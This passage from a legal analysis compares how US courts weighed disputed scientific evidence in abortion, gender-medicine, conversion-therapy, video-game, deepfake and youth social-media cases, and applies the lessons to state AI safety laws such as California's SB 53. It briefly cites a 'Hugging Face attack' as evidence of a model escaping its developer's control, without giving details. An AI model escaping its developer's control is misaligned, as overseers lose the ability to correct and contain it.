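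After that choice, the medical evidence hardly mattered, because Roberts did not have to decide whether the treatments were safe. He wrote that Tennessee had concluded there was an "ongoing debate among medical experts" about risks and benefits, and that its ban "responds directly to that uncertainty," as SCOTUSblog reported. He added that European studies of the treatments "underscore the need for legislative flexibility," according to Bloomberg Government's *Youth Trans Care Ruling Boosts State Power Over Medical Experts* (2025).

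Justice Clarence Thomas joined that opinion but wrote separately about experts. The federal government had argued that the medical community and leading hospitals "overwhelmingly agree" that the treatments can be necessary (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds Tennessee Restriction on Youth Gender Medicine*, 2025). Thomas answered that in political disputes over uncertain science "courts should not assume that self-described experts are correct" (quoted in The Hill's *Clarence Thomas urges courts to end deferring to ‘experts’ on gender-affirming care*). He thought experts have no authority to override a legislature's choice, that no real consensus existed, and that whether children can consent to such treatment is an ethical question for the states. He also accused leading figures in the field of relying on weak evidence and letting ideology shape their guidance.

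No other justice joined Thomas's opinion, so it isn't binding, but both sides in an AI case could cite it. The state could use it against a developer who argues that most computer scientists think catastrophe unlikely. The developer could cite his last complaint against a state that relies heavily on a small circle of researchers who know and fund one another. Thomas's main point favors the state, because he would defer to legislatures rather than experts. A decision nine months later showed that this point would help the state much less in a case about speech.

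### Chiles and consensus about speech

Colorado had a stronger claim to medical consensus than Tennessee. Its law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and 25 other states had already adopted similar bans. The American Psychological Association had found no empirical evidence that therapy in childhood could change adult sexual orientation, and it had collected reports of depression, self-hatred and suicidal thoughts among people who had undergone such treatment. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, sued. The lower courts treated her speech as professional conduct, applied rational-basis review and ruled for the state.

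In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), eight Supreme Court justices disagreed. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law let Chiles support a client's identity but not help the client change it, which made it discrimination by viewpoint, the most suspect kind of speech regulation. He also wrote that calling her words a treatment did not turn them into conduct. The justices sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review instead of striking the law down themselves, but SCOTUSblog reported that they strongly hinted it would fail.

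Gorsuch gave professional consensus almost no weight. Medical consensus "is not static," he wrote, and the standard of care cannot limit what a professional may say. He gave the example of the American Psychiatric Association classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952. Under Colorado's theory, a law punishing counselors who told gay clients that nothing was wrong with them would probably have survived at that time. He did not mention the rule on medical uncertainty.

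Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, did cite it. She argued that states have always enforced standards of medical care, including for treatments that consist of words, and that a legislature can amend its law if the consensus changes. She would have treated a law that departed sharply from medical opinion as possible evidence of censorship. This is a sensible use for consensus, but no other justice adopted her approach.

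Justice Elena Kagan's concurrence is more useful to a state with an AI law. She agreed that Colorado had taken sides, but wrote that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral law would raise "a different and more difficult question." SB 53 arguably fits that description, because it requires developers to publish their own assessments of catastrophic risk but does not tell them what to conclude. A law that required developers to declare their models capable of mass killing, or forbade them to call the models safe, would be much closer to Colorado's. After *Chiles*, a survey showing that 90 percent of researchers agreed with the required statement would not by itself save such a law.

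### What carries over to AI forecasts

The standard of review explains most of these results. Tennessee's evidence failed before a judge who applied intermediate scrutiny, then succeeded under rational-basis review. The rule about medical uncertainty mostly means that the state wins when the evidence is evenly balanced and the challenger has the burden of proof, but the rule does not shift that burden. Breyer weighed the uncertainty against Nebraska because he thought the state had to protect women from a possible danger, while Kennedy weighed it in Congress's favor because he thought the challengers had to prove that a danger existed.

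The quality of the record mattered most in the cases between those extremes. Texas and Louisiana lost because their records did not show that their laws produced a benefit that justified closing clinics. In *Skrmetti* the majority required only a plausible reason for the law, and in *Chiles* the state's studies could not justify the lenient test it wanted. An AI law under intermediate scrutiny would fall in the middle group, where a judge examines what the studies prove.

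A state that relies on *Gonzales* also has to deal with the fact that the doctors there disagreed about a possible side effect of the ban, whether it would harm some women. Congress justified the ban mainly by respect for fetal life, a moral reason that needed no medical proof. With AI, the disputed forecast is the reason for the law. If catastrophe is not a real possibility, SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework loses most of its purpose. An AI law is therefore closer to the Texas rules, which also depended on a disputed claim that they would make people safer.

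A developer would probably ask California to name one incident that a published framework would have prevented, a question like the one the justices asked Texas in *Whole Woman's Health*. The Hugging Face attack would make that question harder for the state, because SB 53 was already in force when it happened. California could reply that a law which makes companies report and learn from failures should not have to prevent every failure in its first year. That reply is reasonable, but the state would need evidence that companies had changed something. *Whole Woman's Health* is weak authority since *Dobbs*, because the right it enforced no longer exists. A challenger would be safer relying on the courts' independent duty to review facts, which Kennedy traced to *Crowell v. Benson*, a 1932 case that had nothing to do with abortion.

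The biggest difference is that the doctors were arguing about operations they had already performed thousands of times. They could count torn cervixes and emergency transfers, and where nobody had done a proper study, somebody could do one. There are no such counts for AI catastrophes. This partly helps the state, because a developer's clean safety record is weak evidence about more capable models it has not yet built, whereas the El Paso clinic's record was strong evidence about the risk to its next patient. But the state can't cite a rate of catastrophes either. Kennedy suggested waiting for a narrower suit with better evidence. That would help less here, because such a suit might produce evidence of how the law burdens one company but little about the chance of a disaster. In any case, he noted that courts give facial challenges more latitude under the First Amendment than he was giving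 the doctors.

The medical cases therefore fit disputes about what current models can do. If two teams of biologists test how much a model helps untrained people and get opposite results, both are measuring something that exists, much as the doctors were. A legislature that believes the more worrying result has a good argument from *Gonzales*, at least if the law regulates conduct. The state would do better to rely on *Turner* to defend a forecast that such help will lead to a deadly attack.

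## Applying Brown: when contested social science is not enough

A developer suing over an AI law would probably rely heavily on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). California had restricted violent video games because some psychologists linked them to aggression, although others disagreed. Under *Turner*, the legislature could have chosen which psychologists to believe. The Supreme Court did not allow California that choice and struck down the law 7–2.

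### The game law and the research behind it

The 2005 law set a fine of up to $1,000 for selling or renting a violent video game to a minor, and required a large "18" on the front of the box. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the violence was patently offensive and the game had no serious artistic or other value for minors. Parents, grandparents, aunts, uncles and guardians could still buy these games for a child. *Social Science, Media Effects & The Supreme Court* (Calvert, Bunker and Bissell, 2012) reports that assemblyman Leland Yee, who wrote the law, claimed that "study upon study" showed harm to children.

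Most of the research came from Craig Anderson, a psychologist at Iowa State University. In one of his experiments, college students who had just played Wolfenstein 3D, a shooting game, gave an opponent longer blasts of noise than students who had played Myst, a puzzle game. Other studies compared how much time young people spent on violent games with how aggressive they were. In 2010 Anderson and his colleagues pooled studies of more than 130,000 players. They concluded that violent games were associated with more aggressive behavior, thoughts and feelings, and with less empathy. The correlation with aggressive behavior was roughly 0.2, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in aggression between people.

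Courts had already been criticizing this work for a decade. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against an Indianapolis ordinance on arcade games because Anderson's studies had not found that a game ever caused anyone to commit a violent act, as opposed to feeling aggressive. When the Ninth Circuit struck down California's law in 2009, it wrote that his research had "readily admitted flaws." The most important was that he had retreated from studying how the effects depended on a player's age, a serious gap in support for a law about minors.

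### Why the evidence failed

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out games for their content. California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that restricting speech was "actually necessary" to solve it. The state conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2011), but argued, citing *Turner*, that the legislature could predict one. Scalia answered that *Turner* had applied intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral law. Under strict scrutiny, the state loses if the evidence leaves the question uncertain, so "ambiguous proof will not suffice."

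He then went through the studies. Most showed a correlation, which does not establish whether violent games make children aggressive or aggressive children choose violent games. The effects were small. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore." Anderson had testified in a similar case that the effects of violent games were "about the same" as those of violent television. He had also found the same effects from Bugs Bunny and Road Runner cartoons, from Sonic the Hedgehog and even from a picture of a gun. California restricted none of these, which made it hard to believe that the state was trying to prevent the harm Anderson had measured.

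Scalia was a little unfair to the experiments. They did test cause and effect, since the researchers decided who played which game. Their real weakness was that they measured noise blasts and word puzzles, while the legislature was worried about violence.

The game industry also had its own age ratings. When the Federal Trade Commission sent unaccompanied minors to buy games rated for players 17 and over, they succeeded about 20 percent of the time. Scalia did not think closing this gap was a compelling interest. AI developers could similarly point out that several of them published safety frameworks before SB 53 required it.

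The phrase "direct causal link" came from California's question to the justices, which The Rutherford Institute (2010) reprinted in its brief supporting the industry. Scalia used the phrase to describe what the state had conceded, and did not write that every content-based law needs such a link. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which struck down a federal law against lying about military medals, four justices did require a direct causal link, but between the restriction and the injury it is supposed to prevent. A state defending an AI law under strict scrutiny should therefore expect to prove both that the models are dangerous and that the law would reduce the danger.

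### Breyer's deference and Alito's caution

Justice Stephen Breyer would have upheld the game law. He listed research on both sides in two long appendixes and admitted that he, like most judges, lacked the expertise "to say definitively who is right." So he relied on bodies such as the American Academy of Pediatrics and the American Psychological Association. They had the expertise, and they had concluded that violent games were particularly likely to harm children. He thought "substantial (though controverted) evidence" of this kind was enough for a court to defer to elected legislators on technical questions, even in a free speech case. (Justice Clarence Thomas also dissented, because he thought the First Amendment did not originally protect speech to minors that bypasses their parents.)

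Scalia replied that he could not see how Breyer could find the state's interest proven without knowing whether its studies were right. This is a good answer because strict scrutiny requires the state to prove the harm. Breyer's best point is that judges who refuse to defer to experts must evaluate the statistics themselves, which they have no training to do.

Later research has supported a modest version of the claim. A 2018 analysis pooled 24 studies that together followed about 17,000 young people over time. It found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. In 2020 the American Psychological Association reaffirmed a small, reliable link to behavior such as yelling and pushing, but said there was not enough evidence to link games to violence. Breyer was right that the studies contained some evidence of an effect, but they still do not show the kind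 of harm that would easily justify restricting speech.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because its wording was too vague. He worried that the majority was demanding evidence that "may not be realistically obtainable." As Calvert and colleagues point out, a university ethics board is unlikely to approve an experiment that might harm children. Alito also warned judges not to assume that a new technology is basically the same as an older one. Its effects may take years to appear, he wrote, and legislators may be better placed to judge them. Scalia had compared violent games to Grimm's fairy tales, but Alito thought playing them might be very different from reading. A state could use this passage against Barthold's comparison of an AI developer to a newspaper editor. But Alito urged caution and did not say that such a law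 would survive.

### How courts have treated political deepfakes

Several states have passed laws against political deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of people doing or saying things they never did. The court cases over these laws are useful because judges had to apply strict scrutiny to a predicted harm from AI.

California's AB 2839 let recipients of a deceptive deepfake sue if it was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (E.D. Cal. 2025), Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest. Legislators had cited robocalls that imitated President Biden and urged people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. An expert added that deepfakes can confuse voters and keep them from the polls. Mendez did not ask for proof that a deepfake had ever changed a result,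 and he did not apply a direct-causal-link test.

California lost because it had not used the least restrictive means. Mendez noted that defamation and privacy law already covered some of the harm, and that the state could have limited the law to lies about matters such as when and where to vote. The state's expert said that false videos spread too quickly for corrections to work. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowd-sourced fact-checking already in use on social media, and Mendez found no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail. (The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down a companion law, AB 2655, on another ground. It conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.)

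Hawaii had a weaker record. In *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026), Judge Shanlyn Park of the federal district court in Hawaii could not tell whether legislators had considered any real examples of deepfakes affecting an election. She also saw no study that clearly supported their finding that deepfakes lead to electoral violence. She still found a compelling interest, relying on expert evidence from the lawsuit that deepfakes can weaken trust in news and may affect how people vote.

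The experts then disagreed about whether fact-checking and other forms of counter-speech would work. Park acknowledged the "competing evidence" and found counter-speech was a workable alternative. Hawaii's own expert agreed that teaching people to recognize deepfakes would help, and objected only that it would take more resources than a ban.

Park also objected to the way the law used risk. It punished people who distributed deepfakes "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate or changing votes. She wrote that defamation and fraud typically require actual harm, while this law required only a "speculative and unquantifiable" risk. She thought speakers would have to assess the risk themselves, and officials could enforce the law according to their own biases. Mendez made a similar complaint about the phrase "reasonably likely" in California's law.

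A developer would probably quote Park against SB 53, since the whole law is about risk. But she was objecting to a law that punished speech because of what the speech might cause. SB 53 mainly requires companies to explain how they manage risk, and its definition of a catastrophe includes figures for deaths and property damage. Her objection applies better to SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Whether a statement about an unmeasured risk is misleading can be a matter of opinion, although the law protects statements that a company makes reasonably and in good faith.

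The Montana ruling of September 2026 adds less, because the judge's reported reasons have little to do with predicted harm. The state's law restricts deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. A former lawmaker and his political committee sued after people filed complaints about their AI-made mailers, which showed candidates holding pride flags. Their lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) relied on the California and Hawaii rulings in a reply brief. KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court* reported that a state official had since concluded that the mailers needed no disclaimer because they were satire. Judge Susan Watters found that the law would likely violate the plaintiffs' First Amendment rights, pointing partly to its exemptions for satire and parody, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against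 enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. She blocked enforcement only against these plaintiffs.

Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes has survived so far mainly because of timing. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) explains that a state lawmaker waited 16 months before asking for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency.

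California and Hawaii each established a compelling interest with less evidence than *Brown* seems to demand, probably because courts have long treated fair elections as one. Both states still lost because they could not show that milder measures would fail. A legislature worried about AI catastrophe should therefore collect evidence about alternatives as well as evidence of danger.

### Proving a link to something that has not happened

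If showing a direct causal link requires observing both cause and effect, nobody can show one for an AI disaster that has not happened, but the danger could still be real. Millions of children had played violent video games, so if the games had made many of them violent, researchers should have been able to detect it. Weak results were therefore some evidence that the harm was small. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence that the risk is small. Even if the risk were 2 percent every year, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 percent.

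The state can instead break the forecast into steps, as it might under *Turner*, and prove the steps it can. After *Brown*, an experiment on whether a model helps untrained people should use a task that resembles the real danger as closely as safety allows. A trial in which volunteers do laboratory work would be more persuasive than a written quiz, which a judge might dismiss as another "explo_e" test. The Hugging Face attack is evidence for a different step, a model's escape from its developer's control.

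Other steps still depend on judgment, and the doubts about them compound. If there were four steps, and a judge thought each had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 41 percent. A 41 percent chance of mass deaths would still be an enormous risk, though it would not prove that a disaster will happen. The state would argue that such a risk is already an "actual problem." *Brown* does not settle whether it is, because California claimed that games were already harming children.

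The Supreme Court has occasionally accepted less proof even under very demanding review. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a federal ban on giving training and advice to foreign terrorist groups without requiring the government to prove every step between the advice and an attack. In *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), it applied strict scrutiny and upheld a state rule against judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money, accepting that public confidence in judges is hard to document. Both cases help a state answer *Brown*, but *Holder* concerned foreign affairs and national security, where federal officials get unusual deference, and in *Williams-Yulee* hardly anyone doubted that the interest was real.

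### Whether Brown dooms AI laws

Some lawyers read *Brown* as a general warning against regulating speech based on disputed research. Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) argued that correlational data cannot overcome basic First Amendment principles, and placed the game studies in a long history of panics about what corrupts children. The same reasoning would defeat a content-based AI law that rested on forecasts, even sincere ones. This limit is sensible because a government can usually find experts who predict harm, and could otherwise use their predictions to restrict speech.

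Others give *Brown* a narrower scope. Smith and Fallow (2011), lawyers for the game industry, explained that the Court demanded very clear proof because it was applying strict scrutiny. They also noted how differently courts treat a government's factual claims from one free speech case to another. Legal scholar Alan Garfield, whom Calvert and colleagues quote, goes further. He argues that courts should hesitate to strike down child-protection laws for lack of proof, because the harm speech does to children is so difficult to prove. That argument is even stronger for a rare catastrophe, but the *Brown* majority did not accept it for games.

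The narrower reading is right about *Brown* itself, because Scalia distinguished *Turner* on the ground that it involved a content-neutral regulation. A law that is content-neutral or regulates only conduct does not have to meet his standard, but SB 53's publishing duties may still have to. Mendez and Park both quoted a 2024 Ninth Circuit ruling that even a "pure 'transparency' measure" faces strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech. California is in the Ninth Circuit, so the state would have to persuade a court that a safety framework is commercial speech or be ready to meet the *Brown* standard.

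The legislature would need to show what voluntary frameworks had left out and whether companies had kept to them. It would also need to explain why the threat of lawsuits after a disaster is not enough. One plausible reason is that the damage could exceed everything a developer owns, so the developer would not expect to pay for all of it.

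## Comparing rulings on social media laws that rest on the same disputed studies

By early 2026 more than twenty states had passed laws dealing with minors on social media and other online services, according to Legal 500's *Eleventh Circuit Developments* (2026). NetChoice, the trade group that also sued over New York's warning labels, has challenged many of them, sometimes with the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The states defend these laws with much the same research, and scientists disagree about what it shows. Judges have read similar studies and ruled both ways. Because the laws also differ, comparing the cases gives only a rough idea of how much the evidence matters.

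### What the researchers disagree about

The states' main evidence is usually Surgeon General Vivek Murthy's 2023 advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Clay, Batchelder and Ritz (2026) reviewed a record that included the advisory when they ruled on an Ohio law in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*. The advisory warned of "ample indicators" that social media can seriously harm children. It cited a study that followed 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 and adjusted for their earlier mental health. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of problems such as depression and anxiety.

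That study can't rule out that something else, such as trouble at home, led to both the heavy use and the depression. Another study in the advisory handles this problem better. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, so economists could compare students who already had it with students who didn't yet. With almost 360,000 observations, they found that its arrival raised depression by 9 percent and anxiety by 12 percent over earlier levels. But they studied college students in the mid-2000s, who used a much simpler site than the ones children use today.

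Murthy cautioned that most earlier research was correlational, concerned adults or young adults, and produced a range of results. He added that the relationship might run in both directions, with unhappy children turning to social media. He also acknowledged that social media gives some young people friends and support, and reported that scientists were broadly concerned that technology companies had not shared the data needed to measure the harm.

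In December 2023 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the literature and was more skeptical. It concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescents' health across the population. The committee still thought some children were at risk and recommended better design standards for platforms.

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, blame smartphones and social media for much of the rise in teenage depression since the early 2010s. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, replies that they mistake correlation for cause, and that troubled teenagers may spend more time online. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology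 use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Haidt argues that such averages hide larger effects on girls and heavy users. He also points out that a girl who quits alone may lose touch with her friends, so studies of individuals could miss the benefit of everyone quitting together.

Larger studies since then have not settled the argument. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children for three years from the age of 9 or 10. When a child's social media use rose, symptoms of depression tended to rise the next year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. Researchers at the University of Manchester followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 and found no sign that more time on social media led to later anxiety or depression.

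A fair-minded judge could conclude from all this that social media probably harms some children, and that nobody knows how many or how badly.

### Three opinions about one Ohio law

Ohio's 2023 law requires a social media company to get a parent's verified consent before a child under 16 opens an account. It applies to sites that target children or that children can be expected to visit. It exempts sites where users only review products or comment on articles from established news outlets. NetChoice sued ten days before the law was due to take effect, and Judge Algenon Marbley of the federal district court struck it down in April 2025. On June 18, 2026, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, reversed his ruling 2–1.

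Both sides had agreed to forgo expert testimony and discovery, the stage at which each can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. So nobody cross-examined a researcher, and NetChoice's members did not have to hand over any internal studies of young users. The judges worked from the advisory, some published articles and sworn statements.

Judge Eric Clay, who wrote the lead opinion, applied strict scrutiny but still upheld the law. He chose that standard because the law required officials to consider a site's subject matter, music and use of celebrities when deciding whether children were likely to visit, and because it favored news.

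Clay conceded that much of the evidence "establishes only correlation," though he thought some experiments suggested causation. He gave two reasons why *Brown*, the violent video game case, did not control. First, California had tried to keep children away from a kind of content, whereas Ohio wanted to reduce the effects of using the platforms, whatever children saw there. Second, California's evidence was weaker. Its studies measured effects such as louder noise blasts a few minutes after a game, while Ohio's linked social media to depression and severe distress about one's appearance. NetChoice had offered no evidence that other media caused the same harm.

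Clay decided that Ohio had enough evidence because the link between social media and children's well-being seemed "neither novel nor implausible." The phrase comes from *Nixon v. Shrink Missouri*, a campaign finance case in which the Supreme Court applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. The Court later applied strict scrutiny in *Brown* and required more than ambiguous proof. Roughly speaking, the link between social media and children's well-being is familiar and plausible, but research has not proven it. Clay's use of the phrase therefore lets a state satisfy strict scrutiny with the evidence it would need under a more lenient test.

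In answering NetChoice's attacks on the evidence, Clay cited the 1994 *Turner* opinion on a point of procedure rather than to justify deferring to Ohio's predictions. He reasoned that any weakness in Ohio's studies would at most create a factual dispute, and that a court should not grant a party victory without a trial while an important fact is in dispute. That is a good reason to deny NetChoice a win without a trial, but it doesn't justify letting Ohio win without one. In 1994 the justices sent the cable case back for more evidence, whereas the Sixth Circuit told Marbley to enter judgment for the state.

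Judge Alice Batchelder's separate ground supports that order better. She relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a company attacking a whole law must address the full range of situations the law covers and show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. Batchelder found that NetChoice had not done this, so its challenge failed regardless of what the studies proved. She did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, and she doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test.

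Batchelder still gave the fullest account of the science. She quoted a study from Ohio's own exhibits that reported earlier reviews had found "small or negligible negative links" between social media use and well-being. She also described a possible "Goldilocks" pattern, in which some older children do better with a little supervised use than with none, but heavy use is harmful.

She gave two answers to the complaint that the evidence was only correlational. First, she cited the advisory's point that the companies hold the data that could settle the question. Second, she said some companies design their platforms to be addictive. A former social media executive had told Congress that his company "took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook," and NetChoice did not rebut the claim that its members design their products this way.

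Judge Kevin Ritz, who dissented, agreed with Clay that strict scrutiny applied, and he did not doubt that social media can harm children. He would have struck the law down because he thought it would do little about the harm. A parent has to consent only once, and the child can then use the site unsupervised. An adult can give consent by calling a toll-free number, and the company has no obvious way to know if the caller is the child's parent. The law also covers sites without the features Ohio blamed for the harm.

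Ritz added that the law would have failed even with stronger studies. He noted that in *Brown* the Supreme Court treated children's access to violent games as a serious social problem and still rejected a parental-consent rule. Clay answered that involving parents would in itself make social media safer for their children. That is plausible, but he cited no study showing that a single act of consent has this effect.

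Clay and Batchelder agreed on little beyond the result. They held that NetChoice could not assert the free speech rights of its members' young users, because the companies profit from the children's attention and their interests might differ from the children's. They also agreed that NetChoice had not proved the law invalid as a whole. No other judge joined Clay's assessment of the evidence, so a state that cites *Yost* to show that correlational studies can satisfy strict scrutiny is relying on one judge's opinion.

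Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, makes two objections to how Clay handled the evidence. The first is that Clay failed to apply *Brown*'s "direct causal link" test, but *Brown* probably did not create such a test. The second, that Clay read the studies far too favorably to Ohio, is stronger. Clay mentioned that social media has benefits and that much of the research is correlational, but he spent most of his account on the harms and the companies' profits. Batchelder, not Clay, reported how small some researchers had found the links to be.

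### Florida and Georgia win for different reasons

Florida's law bars children under 14 from opening social media accounts and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. It covers only platforms that many children use heavily and that combine algorithms with features such as endless scrolling. Judge Mark Walker blocked the law in June 2025, concluding that it would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because it burdened far more speech than necessary.

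The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, first suspended his order in a 2–1 vote in November 2025. Judge Elizabeth Branch stressed that children could still view social media without an account. Judge Robin Rosenbaum called the law "plainly unconstitutional on its face," partly because adults would have to prove their age (WLRN's *Florida gets OK to enforce social media law banning kids under 14* (2025)).

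On October 14, 2026, a panel of the same court unanimously threw out Walker's order. Judge Kevin Newsom found the law content-neutral because it applies regardless of what people discuss on a platform. "Truth Social is just as likely as Instagram to be affected," he wrote, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Florida can enforce state law barring young kids from social media*. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law probably passed.

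Newsom treated protecting minors from addiction to social media as an important interest. Most of the reasoning reported in WLRN's *A federal appeals court upholds Florida's social media law* (2026) concerns how narrowly Florida drafted its law. The restrictions vary with age, limit accounts more than access, and apply only to platforms with particular features and heavy use by children. Newsom limited his holding to the law "as applied to CCIA's members," according to Biometric Update's *Florida can continue to enforce age-based restrictions on social media*. The ruling is preliminary, so the companies can still try to prove their case. NetChoice said it was evaluating its options, which include asking the Supreme Court to take the case.

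A day later the Eleventh Circuit also ruled for Georgia, whose law requires platforms to check ages and get parents' consent for users under 16. The state had told the court that social media increases depression, anxiety and self-harm among minors, according to Valdosta Today's *Georgia Wins Appeal in Legal Battle Over Social Media Parental Consent Law* (2026). The judges did not need to decide whether that was true because, like Batchelder, they applied *Moody* and found that NetChoice had not addressed everything the law covers. They wrote that NetChoice "hasn't provided even a full list of its own members" that the law would affect (CBS News' *Appeals court removes injunction blocking Georgia's social media age verification law*). They also noted that some platforms host pornography, which a state may keep from minors.

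The judges also rejected arguments for blocking the law on the grounds that parts of it were too vague and that a federal statute, Section 230, overrode parts of it. As Sheppard Mullin's *Court Vacates Georgia Social Media Law Injunction* (2026) points out, they did not decide whether the law satisfies the First Amendment. Georgia's victory therefore doesn't show that a court accepted the research.

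### California, Mississippi and the trial courts

California's design code required online businesses to report on whether their services could expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional under strict scrutiny, because the state could have protected children in ways that restricted less speech. The court did not need to decide how harmful social media is to reach that conclusion. It returned most of the other provisions to the trial court for the analysis that *Moody* requires.

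A second California law restricts personalized feeds for minors without a parent's consent. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of it in force. The court found that NetChoice had not shown that most covered companies' feeds express a message, and that it could not litigate the point for individual members without evidence from each about how its algorithm works. But the court blocked a rule that, by default, hid the number of "likes" on posts from minors who viewed them. It considered that rule content-based and applied strict scrutiny, so it used different tests in the same case even though the scientific evidence was the same.

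AEI's *Restricting minors access to social media* reports that a trial judge in Mississippi blocked a parental-consent law and that in July 2025 the Fifth Circuit, without giving reasons, let the state enforce it. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in *NetChoice v. Fitch*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed because he thought NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms justified emergency relief, but he wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional under the Court's precedents. His statement is a useful warning to states, but it does not bind the other justices or evaluate the research.

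The trial judges said more about the studies. In 2024 Judge Robert Shelby blocked a Utah law that required age checks and limited certain features on minors' accounts. The only report Utah offered on social media's mental health effects was the Surgeon General's advisory, which Shelby found more balanced than the state had claimed. He concluded that Utah had not shown a clear causal connection between social media use and harm to minors' mental health. In Ohio, Marbley similarly agreed with NetChoice that nearly all the research was correlational. He also called the law a "breathtakingly blunt instrument," a phrase Ritz later quoted.

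Other trial judges believed the evidence and still ruled against the state. A federal judge in Arkansas wrote that unrestricted social media access "can and does harm minors," but struck down the state's law. In Georgia, Judge Amy Totenberg accepted that concerns about children were legitimate but found they did not justify the restriction on speech. ABC News' *Judge blocks Georgia's social media age verification law, citing free speech concerns* counted Georgia as the ninth state where NetChoice had blocked such a law. By then, only one judge, in Tennessee, had refused to block one, because NetChoice had not shown that anyone would suffer irreparable harm before trial.

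| Court and date | Standard | Evidence | Treatment of the disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| District court, Utah, September 2024 | Strict scrutiny | Surgeon General's advisory | Found no clear causal link | Blocked |
| District court, Ohio, April 2025 | Strict scrutiny | Advisory and published studies | Considered the research mostly correlational | Struck down |
| District court, Georgia, June 2025 | Strict scrutiny | State's evidence of harm to minors | Accepted the concern but found the burden on speech too great | Blocked |
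| Ninth Circuit, California feeds, September 2025 | Strict scrutiny for the rule on "likes" only | State's claims about addiction and mental health | Did not need to resolve it | Mostly left in force |
| Sixth Circuit, Ohio, June 2026 (Clay) | Strict scrutiny | Same record as the Ohio district court | Found the link plausible enough | Upheld |
| Same case (Batchelder) | None chosen | Same record | Described it but decided under *Moody* | Upheld |
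| Same case (Ritz, dissenting) | Strict scrutiny | Same record | Accepted the harm but doubted the remedy | Would strike down |
| Eleventh Circuit, Florida, October 2026 | Intermediate scrutiny | State's case on addictive features | Accepted the interest and examined the fit | Enforceable for now |
| Eleventh Circuit, Georgia, October 2026 | None chosen | State's evidence of harm to minors | Did not reach it | Enforceable for now |

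### Which difference best predicts the result

A judge's opinion of the studies does not reliably predict how that judge will rule. Shelby and Marbley thought the evidence was too weak, and the judges in Arkansas and Georgia found it more convincing, but all four ruled against the state. In the Ohio case, Ritz accepted that there was harm but voted to strike down the law. Clay voted to uphold it, although he admitted that the evidence in the record was largely correlational.

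The legal test is a better guide to the outcome, if we set aside the rulings based on *Moody*, standing or Section 230. Clay is the only judge discussed here who applied strict scrutiny to a restriction and upheld it. The clearest win for a state on the merits came in Florida, under intermediate scrutiny. But Walker had applied the same test to the same law and blocked it, so the test doesn't always determine the outcome.

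Walker and Newsom disagreed mainly about how much speech Florida's law would burden, and Clay and Ritz about whether one act of consent would help. Both pairs of judges were closer to agreeing on the danger than on the remedy. A state that spends all its effort proving the danger may therefore neglect the part of its case that is more likely to fail.

Timing is another possible explanation, because the appeals courts ruled later than most of the trial judges and had newer precedents to follow. Totenberg blocked Georgia's law on June 26, 2025, one day before the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and applied intermediate scrutiny to age checks on pornography websites. Judges who find the evidence of harm convincing may also be quicker to call a law content-neutral. If so, the evidence would influence the result through the choice of test, and this comparison would understate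 its importance.

### What this suggests for AI laws

SB 53 covers developers based on computing power and revenue, regardless of anyone's message, much as Florida's law covers platforms based on their features. Its requirements for large developers are closer to those of California's design code. They must assess risks and publish how they manage them, and the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the design code's duty to write risk reports. California can answer that the design code required companies to judge whether other people's speech was harmful, whereas SB 53 concerns cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. This difference is real, but it might not be enough for a court that sees any compelled opinion about risk as content-based. New York and Illinois are outside the Ninth Circuit, so their courts could reach a different answer.

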